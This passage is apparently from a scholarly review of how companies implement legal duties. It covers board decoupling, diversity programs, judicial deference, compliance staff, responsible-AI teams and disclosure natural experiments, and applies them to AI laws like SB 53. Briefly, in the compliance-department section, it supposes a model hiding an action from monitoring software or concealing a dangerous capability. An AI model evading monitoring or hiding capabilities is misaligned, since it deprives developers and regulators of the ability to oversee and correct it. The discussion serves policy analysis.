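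*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) made the same comparison for share buybacks, in which a company spends cash on its own shares. It used six years of data from the period when buybacks were becoming popular. Companies again failed to follow through more often when top executives were powerful relative to the board. A company was also more likely to announce a buyback and not carry it out if its directors sat on the boards of other companies that had done the same, or if it had left an earlier policy unimplemented. Directors seem to have learned, from each other and from experience, that an announcement alone was enough.

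In a 1998 article, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac reported that share prices rose when companies announced incentive plans, even when the companies didn't go on to implement them.

Authorizing a buyback only permits a company to buy shares, and a board may leave one unfinished for good reasons, such as a rise in the share price or a need for cash. But these reasons don't readily explain why unfinished buybacks were concentrated among companies with powerful executives and particular board ties. The more serious limitation for a study of law is that the companies were trying to please investors, not comply with a statute. Westphal and Zajac also relied on a public record of what each company did after the announcement, and there is no equivalent record of how long an AI developer's staff spent on a test that its framework promised.

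### Which diversity measures led to more diverse management

Lauren Edelman's survey did not show whether equal-opportunity structures helped. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, studied that question using federal data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Employers above a certain size must report the race and sex of their staff to the government every year. The sociologists matched these reports with interviews in which personnel managers said which diversity measures their workplace had adopted and when.

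They estimated how each measure changed the odds that a manager was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man. The odds are a group's share of management jobs divided by everyone else's share. They mainly compared each workplace with itself at other times, so permanent differences between employers, such as one being more progressive, can't produce the result. They also accounted for changes that affected all employers in a given year.

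| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men | Workplaces with it in 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% | 19% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% | 11% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | No clear change | +4% | 63% |
| Mentoring program | No clear change | +24% | No clear change | 11% |
| Networking program | +8% | No clear change | –9% | 19% |
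| Diversity ratings for managers | +6% | No clear change | –8% | 19% |
| Diversity training | No clear change | –7% | No clear change | 39% |

The first three measures, which make a particular person or group responsible for progress, did best. Training and ratings, which try to change how individual managers think and behave, did worst. Yet training was the most popular measure that the government didn't require of anyone.

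Both sides of the debate about symbolic compliance can use these results. A skeptic can point out that many employers spent money on training that had no measurable benefit for the people it was meant to help, and that employers cite such programs in court. But the results are also evidence against treating every new office as a symbol. Lauren Edelman had counted equal-opportunity offices as visible signs of attention to law, but full-time diversity staff, their later equivalent, were among the few measures that helped all three groups. Earlier work by Edelman and Stephen Petterson, which Kalev and colleagues discuss, suggests one way this happens. Equal-opportunity departments didn't increase diversity directly, but they expanded recruitment programs, which did.

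Assigning responsibility also made other measures work better. Where a workplace had a committee, dedicated staff or an affirmative action plan, training did more for white women's prospects and mentoring did more for Black women's. This finding is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's account, in which rules have little effect on daily work when nobody inspects that work. It also gives some support to the clause in Illinois's AI law that has auditors assess whether the senior staff responsible for implementation have enough authority.

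External enforcement also made a difference. Employers with federal contracts had to follow affirmative action rules, but signing a contract didn't by itself lead to more women or Black managers. A federal compliance review, which about a third of the contractors in the sample had faced, raised the odds of being a manager by about 8 percent each for white women and Black men. Discrimination lawsuits raised the odds for white women, Black women and Black men, by 15 percent for white women. Training raised the odds for white women and Black men by roughly a tenth among contractors, but lowered them for white women and Black women by similar amounts among other employers. Kalev and colleagues think contractors did better because the rules led them to put somebody in charge of compliance.

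The gains were small in absolute terms. A diversity committee raised Black women's share of management jobs from 1.4 to 1.8 percent in the average workplace that set one up. The federal category of "management" covers every job above first-line supervisor, so the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone reached executive positions.

### Did the measures cause the change?

Employers choose whether to set up a diversity committee, and those that do may differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison of the two groups can mislead. In an older study of 89 California state agencies, those with affirmative action programs were more integrated to begin with and may have had less room to improve. They integrated their jobs more slowly than agencies without programs, but that doesn't necessarily mean the programs were harmful.

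Kalev and colleagues tried to rule out this kind of error in several ways. They reran the analysis using only employers that adopted a given measure at some point, to avoid comparing committed employers with indifferent ones. They checked whether an event in the two or three years before adoption, such as the threat of a lawsuit, could have caused both the new measure and the new hires. They also dropped the years before 1990, for which managers' memories were least reliable. The main results held each time. They found no sign that early adopters benefited more from a measure than late ones, although one might expect late adopters to be copying others for the sake of appearances.

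These checks can't rule out a cause that begins at the same time as the measure. Suppose a new chief executive who cares about discrimination appoints a committee in her first month and also starts promoting more women herself. The analysis would attribute the effect of her promotions to the committee. Her arrival doesn't as easily explain why committees show a benefit and training doesn't, because an executive like her would probably have introduced both. The ranking of the measures is therefore more reliable than the exact size of any one effect.

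The researchers also recorded only whether a workplace had a measure, so a committee that met weekly counted the same as one that never met. If some committees existed only on paper, the average effect understates what an active committee achieved. *Designing more effective practices for reducing workplace inequality* (2020), a later review of research on affirmative action, targeted personnel management, training and accountability, focuses more on how each practice is designed. A court or regulator would need the same information, because two employers can truthfully report the same program even if only one of the programs works.

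A policy can change practice even when employers fall short of it. The economist Jonathan Leonard studied 3,091 federal contractors whose affirmative action plans set targets for hiring women and Black workers. The targets were far too optimistic, and almost no employer met them. Yet employers that set higher targets hired more people from these groups. An inspector who checked only whether each company had met its targets would have missed this effect.

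### How judges treated these structures

Legal endogeneity also requires courts to accept employers' structures as evidence of compliance. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested this on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They listed more than 51,000 district and appeals court opinions by date and took every fiftieth. They left out the Supreme Court, whose decisions bind the other courts. Law students with at least 100 hours of training read the opinions for 45 types of structure, from antidiscrimination policies to layoff plans.

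The coders recorded how far the judge relied on each structure. *Reference* means only that the judge mentions it, for example by noting that the company had a grievance procedure. *Relevance* means that the judge treats the structure as bearing on whether discrimination took place. *Deference* means that the judge takes it as a sign that the employer didn't discriminate, without seriously examining whether it was any good.

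The team published a further analysis of the same opinions four years later. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, describe three ways in which judges defer:

- **The judge never asks whether the structure is adequate.** In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court overturned a finding of race discrimination. It noted that the dismissed man hadn't used the hospital's grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him that doing so would be "useless".
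- **The judge calls the structure adequate despite strong evidence against it.** In *Lacy v. Ameritech* (1988), the company had chosen whom to lay off with a formal rating system. The court approved the system and dismissed as irrelevant the plaintiff's examples of white colleagues who had received better treatment under it.
- **The judge admits that the structure is flawed and relies on it anyway.** In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's harassment policy told the plaintiff to complain first to her supervisor, the man she was accusing. The court ruled for the employer, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

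Under this definition, a judge who examines a policy and approves it isn't deferring, even if the examination is brief or the conclusion is wrong. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The court read the rule, found that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for her.

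Deference became more common over time. In the district courts, it appeared in 20 to 30 percent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 percent by 1999. In the appeals courts, it rose from none before 1980 to almost 30 percent by the mid-1990s. The increase is fairly modest in the district courts, which account for two-thirds of the opinions. The early appeals court figure rests on few cases, because the average opinion in the sample dates from 1990.

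According to Edelman and colleagues, judges deferred most when plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal claim depended on something nobody can observe directly. In a disparate treatment claim, the usual example, an employee alleges that the employer deliberately treated her worse because of a trait such as her race. The judge has to infer the employer's intent, and a formal procedure looks like evidence of good intentions.

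Judges deferred more often in these cases than in harassment cases. This suggests that they were not simply applying precedent, because the Supreme Court had made complaint procedures part of an employer's defense only for harassment, and only in 1998. Most of the increase in deference came before 1998 but after personnel advisers had begun promising employers that courts would give them credit, so the order of events broadly matches the theory.

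### Did deference cost employees their cases?

Employees won at least something in 43 percent of the opinions. Krieger and colleagues estimated that a plaintiff's odds of winning anything fell by about two-thirds for each structure the judge deferred to, after controlling for the type of claim, the plaintiff's race and sex, the year, and whether a union or public-interest group was involved. Deference to one structure would lower an even chance of winning to about 25 percent, compared with 23 percent if the judge had examined the structure and found it adequate. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer almost as much as one found adequate, and judges deferred to nearly twice as many structures as they examined and approved.

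One objection is that judges may decide first and find their reasons later. A judge who has already concluded that a claim is weak might mention the company's grievance procedure to fill out the opinion. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't reveal how a judge reasoned, but they offer three replies.

Deference was more strongly associated with employer victories among liberal judges than among conservative ones, so conservative judges looking for an excuse to side with employers can't explain the pattern. The association also persists among opinions by the same judge, so it doesn't merely reflect some judges being both deferential and hostile to employees. At summary judgment, which lets an employer win without a trial, a judge must draw all reasonable inferences in the employee's favor. Treating a policy as proof of fairness is an inference in the employer's favor, so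 a judge who wanted to justify a decision already made would have good reason not to do it openly. Yet the association was just as strong in 450 summary judgment opinions. The researchers conclude that judges often don't notice they are making an inference.

None of these replies addresses the strength of the individual case, which the coders didn't measure. The same judge may write a short, uncritical opinion when a claim is hopeless and a careful one when it is close. The hopeless claim would lose with or without the grievance procedure, but its loss would look like an effect of deference. The two-thirds figure is probably best read as an upper estimate of the harm from deference in these opinions, though the coders' narrow definition of deference biases it downward.

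Laboratory evidence makes the proposed mechanism more plausible. In experiments by the psychologist Cheryl Kaiser and her collaborators, white and male participants judged a hypothetical company fairer to minorities and women if its description mentioned diversity structures, even when they also read facts showing that the company had disadvantaged those groups. The participants weren't judges and had no legal training to restrain them, but the researchers controlled who read about the structures, so weak claims can't explain the result.

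Krieger and colleagues add that deference is harmful regardless of the direction of causation, because employers who see others win with untested procedures will keep relying on such procedures.

The sample also leaves out most disputes, because the parties usually settle or drop a case before a judge writes an opinion. Krieger and colleagues think this makes their estimates conservative, since a lawyer may turn away an employee who never used the company's grievance procedure. Settlements could instead inflate the estimates if employers tend to settle the claims they expect to lose.

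### When deference might be right

Deference may do no harm where a procedure works, and the coders didn't measure whether any of the structures did.

The findings on diversity measures cover hiring and promotion rather than individual disputes, but they suggest that a judge should give some weight to a committee with real responsibility and hardly any to a training course. Even such a committee is weak evidence about why a manager fired a particular employee, though it may raise the number of Black women in management across the workplace. To find out why she was fired, the judge has to look at how the company handled her case, and judges skip that step when they defer to such measures.

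The sociologists Frank Dobbin and Alexandra Kalev later studied the procedures that the Supreme Court had credited in 1998, using data on 805 companies over 32 years, in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019). Harassment often drives women to quit, so they reasoned that a program that reduced it should leave a company with more women managers. The number of women managers fell after companies introduced harassment grievance procedures, and also after they introduced training that told all employees what was forbidden. Training that taught managers to spot trouble and intervene had the opposite effect.

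The number of women managers is an indirect measure of harassment, and companies may introduce a procedure because they already have a problem. Still, the result makes it harder to defend judges' assumption that a grievance procedure must do some good. It also complicates the earlier finding that diversity training was ineffective, since the outcome depended on the training's content and who attended.

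There seems to be no comparable count of judicial deference after 1999, so nearly all the cases decided since the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling on harassment are uncounted. That ruling may have led lower courts to examine procedures more closely, or they may have followed the judge in *Leopold*, who wrote two years after it.

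## Interviews and observation inside compliance departments

Most workplace discrimination complaints never reach a judge. An employee who complains usually goes to someone inside the company, who decides what kind of problem she has. Researchers have interviewed these decision-makers, and a few have watched them work for long periods. The samples are small, but this research shows how companies handle a legal duty day to day, which surveys and court opinions can't do.

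### How complaint handlers redefined complaints

For *Employers' Handling of Discrimination Complaints* (1991), Edelman, Erlanger and Lande interviewed the staff who handled discrimination complaints at ten large organizations in the American Midwest, including a bank, two hospitals, a college and a bottling company. The interviews lasted about two hours, and everyone interviewed had dealt with at least five complaints for their employer.

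Nine of the ten handlers said that avoiding lawsuits was a major reason for having an internal procedure. Yet none used the legal tests for discrimination to decide a case. They asked whether the employee had been treated fairly, and only three said that fairness meant consistency with the law.

This standard affected what complaint handlers found. When an employee alleged sexual harassment, one handler concluded that the accused man "was putting down everybody" and brought in a psychologist to help the group work as a team. When a disabled employee complained that managers hadn't provided an accommodation, the handler blamed poor work assignments throughout the area. Handlers often resolved perceived personality clashes by moving someone to another part of the company. They sometimes disciplined or dismissed offenders, but none of the employers paid compensation. One company fired a man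 for sexual harassment and told his colleagues only that he no longer worked there.

An employee might still do better with the handler than in court. Six of the ten handlers usually finished a case within two weeks, and they could fix problems that no law covered. A lawsuit takes much longer, and most plaintiffs lose. The disadvantage falls mainly on other employees, because a private settlement produces no ruling that they can cite. The published version of the study, *Internal Dispute Resolution* (1993), concluded that absorbing law into management may extend the law's reach but may also undermine legal rights by playing down discrimination.

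The handlers were describing their own work, and the researchers couldn't check whether the complaints the handlers redefined had involved discrimination. Some were probably personality clashes. The study shows that handlers had the discretion to relabel a complaint, but not how often they did so wrongly.

Staff at a frontier developer may have similar discretion. If a model hides an action from the software that monitors it, an engineer could treat this as a bug and fix it, or ask whether it is a critical safety incident under SB 53. The fix may be equally good either way, but if nobody asks the legal question, the developer won't report the incident to the state, even if SB 53 requires it to.

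### Privacy officers and engineers

Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) gives a more encouraging account of corporate privacy, based on interviews with American chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data. The officers described a growing effort to avoid violating consumers' expectations, which went beyond getting consent to a privacy notice, even though critics had called US privacy law weak and incomplete. Bamberger and Mulligan attributed this effort to several pressures, including privacy advocates, the media, and the emergence of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) as a privacy regulator.

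Bamberger and Mulligan's later book, *Privacy on the Ground*, extended their research to Germany, France, Spain and the UK. American and German officers had the broadest view of privacy. According to the publisher's summary, companies in more rule-bound countries such as France and Spain tended toward compliance processes instead of building privacy into their work. Some companies placed privacy staff in individual business units, where they could spot problems earlier than an officer at headquarters.

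These findings complicate the theory of legal endogeneity, in which ambiguous law gives companies room to define compliance for themselves. Ambiguity seems to have helped the privacy officers. The FTC polices "unfair or deceptive" practices case by case, so an officer could tell her chief executive that no checklist would guarantee protection from enforcement. Both accounts could be true if an open-ended law lets companies choose what compliance means, but an active regulator makes a superficial definition risky. However, the five countries differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of regulation. The four European countries were all implementing the same EU privacy directive, so its text alone can't explain why German companies differed from French and Spanish ones.

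In *Designing Without Privacy*, the law professor Ari Waldman (2018) asked whether the officers' ideas reached the people who build products. He started from a series of popular apps that seemed to ignore privacy. The first version of Pokémon Go, for example, gained full access to the Google accounts of players who signed in through Google. Over 16 months in 2016 and 2017, Waldman interviewed nearly 80 technologists, and the article draws on the interviews with those who had experience at high-tech companies. He also interviewed 14 lawyers at private firms and observed some product development.

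Many of the engineers thought privacy meant encryption or giving users notice. Few remembered meeting one-on-one with a lawyer or privacy professional about their designs, and many considered privacy outside their job. Waldman concluded that the engineers' narrow view of privacy ended up in products because engineers designed them.

Waldman went further in later work, including *Privacy Law's False Promise*, where he argued that assessments, policies and audit trails were coming to substitute for the protection that privacy law was meant to provide. For example, an engineer can change a product without opening the assessment that the compliance team filed about it.

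The two projects' findings may differ partly because the researchers interviewed different kinds of people. Bamberger and Mulligan started with officers whom their peers had named as industry leaders. These officers probably worked at companies that took privacy unusually seriously, and they had reason to present their own influence favorably. Waldman interviewed engineers, who may not know that a privacy officer changed a product plan before it reached them. He found about a third of his interviewees through other interviewees and some by approaching people at conferences. He doesn't claim that they represent the industry. He also left out in-house lawyers, who may have more contact with engineers than outside counsel do.

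Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different companies. The disagreement would then be evidence only that some companies have stronger programs than others, not that officers' policies fail to reach engineers. A study of decoupling therefore needs to interview officers and engineers at the same company. Bamberger and Mulligan told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had interviewed engineers and others at the officers' companies for the book, so their evidence doesn't rest on executives alone.

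The two projects largely agree about regulators. Waldman found that companies that had faced strong regulatory intervention were better at building privacy into design. His evidence supports the view that regulators can give privacy staff influence, but he doubts that a senior privacy officer alone can spread that influence through the company.

### When a rule begins to govern daily work

*The Myth Incarnate* (2010), sociologist Tim Hallett's two-year ethnography of an urban elementary school, describes a case of recoupling, in which a formal rule took hold in practice. The school had long been committed to accountability on paper, while its teachers largely ran their classrooms as they chose. A new principal took accountability seriously, monitoring classrooms closely and expecting teachers to follow uniform practices.

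Hallett called the teachers' reaction "turmoil". They had lost their routines and no longer knew what a good teacher was supposed to do. Many came to remember the earlier period as more orderly than it had been, and they organized against the principal. The gap between policy and practice had left teachers room to use their own judgment, which they valued, and closing the gap took that away.

Hallett studied only one school, which can't show how often recoupling causes this much conflict, and a less confrontational principal might have met less resistance. But the study suggests that staff complaints are a poor guide to whether a rule is working. Engineers may resent a new testing requirement because it is pointless or because it is the first one that has constrained them.

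In *Governing the Gap* (2011), Ruthanne Huising and Susan Silbey studied a research university that was building a new system for managing environmental, health and safety risks after a federal enforcement action. Laboratories are hard to govern by uniform rules because scientists constantly change their experiments and value their independence. Huising and Silbey found that some staff accepted that practice would never match the rules exactly and worked to keep the difference small.

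These staff went into the laboratories, asked open-ended questions and combined what different people told them. They looked for arrangements that met the purpose of a rule without stopping the research. For example, a coordinator who keeps finding unlabeled bottles might discover that the labels are stored on another floor and move them. Writing up the same violation every month would produce a better record, but the bottles would still be unlabeled.

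In *To Hive or to Hold?* (2015), Huising compared two groups of safety professionals who worked with university laboratories and had formal authority. The radiation safety specialists kept doing menial tasks in the labs themselves and came to know the researchers, who tended to follow their advice. The biosafety specialists had handed much of this work to others, and researchers were less willing to listen to them.

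This kind of work depends on staff who can recognize a hazard. A coordinator can see an unlabeled bottle, but a safety officer at an AI developer may sit beside the engineers every day and still not know whether a model is hiding a dangerous capability. Working closely with colleagues can also make it harder to report them. A coordinator who adapts a rule needs to understand its purpose well, or she may remove the protection it was supposed to provide.

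### Research on responsible AI teams

Technology companies use "responsible AI" as a broad term for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies, published up to August 2025, of the people who do this work. Interviews were the main method in 106 of them, with an average of 27 participants. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they know the industry well, but their employer has a stake in the subject.

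The review found that companies had moved from improvised work to established roles and procedures. In early studies, engineers often tested for bias only after a public embarrassment, or because one employee insisted. Studies published since 2023 describe dedicated staff, regular testing and internal databases of failures. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they perceived a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing separate samples, though what people say they take seriously may differ from what they do.

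Resources didn't keep pace with the new roles. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners said product teams' deadlines left them time for only superficial evaluations, and that managers resisted work that would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners feared their own procedures were turning into box-ticking.

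The studies contain examples of both kinds of decoupling. Policy-practice decoupling appeared in finance, healthcare and hiring, where existing laws apply. Companies there often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do it. Means-ends decoupling appeared in other companies, where practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which ones suited their system, so they couldn't tell from the results whether the system was fair.

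According to Deng and colleagues, practitioners often cited legal risk to persuade managers to fund their work, sometimes before a law had taken effect. A transparency duty might therefore help a safety team even if regulators never bring a case. But the team could also spend its new budget on documents. At some companies, managers now assess staff partly on whether they produce good documentation, which encourages people to keep records but not necessarily to act on them.

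### One startup and the EU AI Act

Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied how a development team at an AI startup responds to specific legal requirements. The startup makes training software for industrial workplaces, and Jarvers was its AI governance officer. In a 90-minute session in November 2025, three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner discussed how to meet each of 14 requirements drawn from the EU AI Act and ranked their ideas by impact and effort. The researchers then followed the work for eight weeks.

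The team related to the requirements in three ways, and some requirements fitted more than one.

| How the team saw the requirement | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| It served a goal the team already had | Automatic logging of events | Installed a monitoring tool that the team had already planned to use for debugging |
| Existing practice already met it | Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Checked the product and documented what it already did |
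| It seemed disconnected from the work | Detailed technical documentation | Began with diagrams of the system, but saw "negligible" value beyond compliance |

Staff gave high ratings to requirements that helped users or developers. They gave low ratings to technical documentation and formal risk management, which they thought mainly served auditors, and to data governance, which they couldn't see how to apply. After the workshop, one participant said that governance seemed less like a "necessary evil". Even so, seven of the eight participants agreed that it competed with product improvements for time and resources.

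Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos argue that staff engage more seriously when they understand how a requirement improves the product. The results also suggest a less hopeful reading, because the team most readily accepted requirements for things it already wanted or did, where the law had the least to change. The logging duty may have made the tool a higher priority, but the team would probably have installed it anyway. The team was most inclined to treat requirements as paperwork when they called for new work.

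The evidence comes from one small team, whose members answered questions from a colleague who worked in governance. An outside facilitator helped run the session, but participants may still have softened their answers out of politeness. The company had also chosen to prepare early for rules on "high-risk" AI systems, although those rules didn't cover its current products. They are separate from the AI Act's duties on developers of the most capable models.

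The state frontier laws rely heavily on the kind of requirement that this team disliked. A published framework and a quarterly summary for the Office of Emergency Services mainly help outsiders check on a developer. Engineers might reasonably see little benefit to their own work, but an outside check doesn't have to be useful to them.

### Authority, access, timing and reporting lines

Several features seem to separate compliance staff who influence decisions from those who only record them. One is the authority to stop work, which matters most when a safety concern would delay a launch. Deng and colleagues found that internal review boards for AI remained fairly rare and often lacked clear authority. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos discuss research by Sanna Ali and colleagues, which found that ethics staff without formal authority had to rely on persuasion and took personal risks when they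 pressed a point. But the biosafety specialists Huising studied had formal authority and still struggled, so a formal veto may do little if the people a specialist needs to stop don't know her.

Regular access to engineers helps compliance staff learn about a problem while someone can still fix it. The engineers Waldman studied rarely met privacy staff, whereas the coordinators Huising and Silbey studied were often in the laboratories. Both groups can learn from this contact. The startup's developers knew which tools they were about to install, and their governance officer might not have connected those plans to the logging duty if he had worked through the law by himself.

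The timing of a review determines what it can change. A reviewer who sees a model before training ends can ask for different data or another test, but by the week of the launch she may only be able to approve the model, delay it or record her objections. Deng and colleagues describe leaving responsible AI work until just before or after deployment as a common failure. SB 53 requires a transparency report by the day of release, so a developer can comply with a report written after the decision to release was final.

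The evidence on reporting lines is weaker. The privacy officers in Bamberger and Mulligan's study had access to senior executives, which probably helped them. Waldman found that independent privacy departments tended to take a hands-off approach, so a separate department may not be safer than one that answers to product managers. Independence can protect a reviewer from pressure, but it can also keep her out of the meetings where people make decisions. The complaint handlers had the opposite problem, since they were close to management and owed their careers to it.

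These features are hard to separate in practice, because a company whose leaders care about safety will probably adopt several of them at once and might build safer products even without them.

### What interviews cannot establish

Interviews are good for learning how people understand a duty and where they meet resistance, but much worse for establishing whether the duty changed a decision. An engineer may believe that a legal review delayed a release when executives had already postponed it for commercial reasons. People also forget, and staff who feel strongly about their work may be more willing to be interviewed. Confidentiality encourages candor, but it prevents other researchers from checking an account against the company's records.

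Observation avoids some of these problems because a researcher can compare what people say with what they do, but it is slow and requires a company's permission. Only three of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and question them about it, and only two ran controlled experiments.

Published fieldwork inside frontier developers appears to be scarce. Most studies in the review concerned older kinds of AI, and Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the places researchers should study next. Findings from other technology companies may not apply to frontier developers, where the people who assess a model's dangers may be skilled researchers who work alongside those who train it. That could give them more influence than Waldman's privacy lawyers had, but also make it more awkward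 to hold up a colleague's project.

Illinois's audits may eventually supply some of the missing evidence, since they will cover the authority of senior safety staff. But auditors who interview those staff will have the same difficulty as sociologists in telling whether the staff have real influence or only say confidently that they do.

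## Natural experiments and randomized trials on disclosure, inspection and auditing

To learn whether a legal duty changed what companies did, researchers need similar companies that didn't have the duty. Sometimes a law provides this comparison by accident, for instance by covering large utilities and exempting small ones. Economists call this a natural experiment. In a randomized trial, a lottery determines which companies face the duty, so the two groups should differ only by chance.

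Most natural experiments rely on the same arithmetic. Researchers measure the change in the group that the law covers and subtract the change in a comparison group over the same period:

effect = (covered group after − covered group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before).

If injuries fall by 20 percent at the companies a new law covers and by 15 percent elsewhere, the estimated effect is 5 percentage points. The subtraction removes the influence of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession, but not of something that happened to only one group at about the time the law took effect.

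### Reports to water customers and mine investors

In 1996, Congress began requiring community water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on contaminants in their water and violations of drinking-water standards. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities had to mail the report to every customer, while smaller ones could publicize it less directly. They estimated that the mailing requirement cut total violations at the larger utilities by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by even more.

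The reporting duty set no new limit on any contaminant. Both the utilities and the state already knew about the violations, so the main change was that customers now heard about them too. Most households can't switch to another water supplier, so lost business is an unlikely explanation. Managers may have feared angry calls to the town officials who oversaw them.

But large and small utilities differ in other ways. If large ones were already investing more in treatment plants during the late 1990s, part of the improvement would have happened anyway. A utility might also find fewer problems by testing less, though skipping a required test is itself a violation.

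A mine safety rule gives a cleaner test of what publicity adds, because the records it covers were already public. Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners weren't registered and so didn't have to file such reports.

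The sample included 151 registered mine owners, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. Federal inspectors issued about 11 percent fewer citations per inspection hour at their mines, relative to the comparison group, and injuries fell by 13 percent. Productivity also fell, which suggests that the mines became safer by working more slowly, since a company that had only improved its paperwork would have had no obvious reason to produce less.

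Investors seem to have been the audience that mattered. An early version of the research, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, examined share prices around the disclosure of an "imminent danger order", which an inspector issues when a hazard could kill or seriously injure someone at any moment. The owner's market value fell by 0.39 percent on average. A company worth $10 billion would lose $39 million, far more than many regulators could fine it for one violation.

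The result is difficult to interpret because Congress passed the rule a few months after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. A large listed company owned the mine, and other listed companies may have tightened their safety practices because of the disaster or the public attention that followed. Comparing them with unlisted owners wouldn't remove that effect if the listed companies reacted more strongly. But the fall in share prices after individual disclosures is harder to attribute to the explosion, and it supports the view that some investors hadn't noticed safety records until they appeared in a financial report.

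### Report cards that changed which patients got surgery

A disclosure duty can change conduct and still do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing "report cards" on coronary bypass surgery, which listed patient death rates for each hospital or surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that a hospital wouldn't look bad simply for accepting difficult cases.

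No risk adjustment captures everything a surgeon can see. Suppose a surgeon notices that a patient is much frailer than his records suggest. If she operates and he dies, the state's formula makes no allowance for the extra frailty, and her published record suffers as much as if a healthier patient had died. She can protect her record by recommending another treatment.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this using national data on elderly Medicare patients at risk for cardiac surgery. It compared patients in the two report-card states with patients elsewhere, including people who never had an operation. Including them mattered because a study of surgical patients alone would have found falling death rates and might have attributed them to better surgery.

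The researchers found that providers had become more selective. Hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and instead gave them less effective therapies that the report cards didn't cover, according to *Is more information better?*, the University of Bristol's summary of the article. One benefit of the report cards, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that a larger share of the sicker cardiac patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for complex cases.

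Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards raised spending on care and worsened health, particularly for sicker patients, and reduced welfare overall, at least in the short run. Their conclusion leaves open whether better risk adjustment would later have reduced the incentive to avoid difficult cases.

The surgeons improved the published death rates by changing which patients the rates covered. This isn't policy-practice decoupling, because they weren't ignoring a rule or complying only on paper. Independent checks wouldn't have prevented the change, because the rates could still have been accurate.

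### The restaurant grades of Los Angeles

For years, the favorite example of successful disclosure was Los Angeles County's hygiene grading of restaurants, which began in January 1998 and put a letter grade in restaurant windows. In 2003, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen by about 5 percent, that restaurants earned more when they received an A, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness had fallen by about 20 percent compared with the rest of California.

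Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader 2019) reports that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the adoption debates it identified. Ho and his coauthors were planning their own grading trial near Seattle and had assumed the finding was right. But they discovered that hospital admissions vary so much from year to year that even a 20 percent fall would be hard to detect, so they went back to the Los Angeles data to find out why the fall had been so clear there.

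Jin and Leslie used data from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues collected hospital records back to 1983 and state records of reported salmonella cases back to 1964. The longer records show one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history, which hit the southern counties in the mid-1990s. Investigators traced much of it to contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Egg producers then introduced stricter safety practices, and cases fell sharply just as Los Angeles began grading restaurants.

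Neighboring Orange County went through the same outbreak but has never graded restaurants in modern times.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from January 1998) | 25.2 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Cases fell by a little over half in both Los Angeles and Orange counties. More than a third of the fall in Los Angeles came before 1998, and in 1998 Orange County improved about twice as fast.

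Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, in which they applied the same statistical model to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The model estimated an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles, although none of those counties had changed its grading policy.

Their other objection concerns the model. Jin and Leslie used two comparisons, one with the rest of California and one with digestive illnesses that don't come from food. Their equation assumed that, outside Los Angeles, foodborne and other digestive admissions followed the same trend. In the rest of Southern California, they moved in opposite directions. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, where a change of 0.01 is roughly 1 percent, the changes after 1998 were as follows:

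| | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodborne admissions | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Other digestive admissions | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

Subtracting the second difference from the first leaves about 0.01 (0.02 before rounding), so grading had no visible effect. The original equation instead fitted a single trend of −0.05 to both kinds of illness in the comparison counties. Against that trend, Los Angeles seemed to have an unusually large fall in foodborne admissions and an unusually large rise in other admissions, and the gap between the two was estimated as an effect of −0.28.

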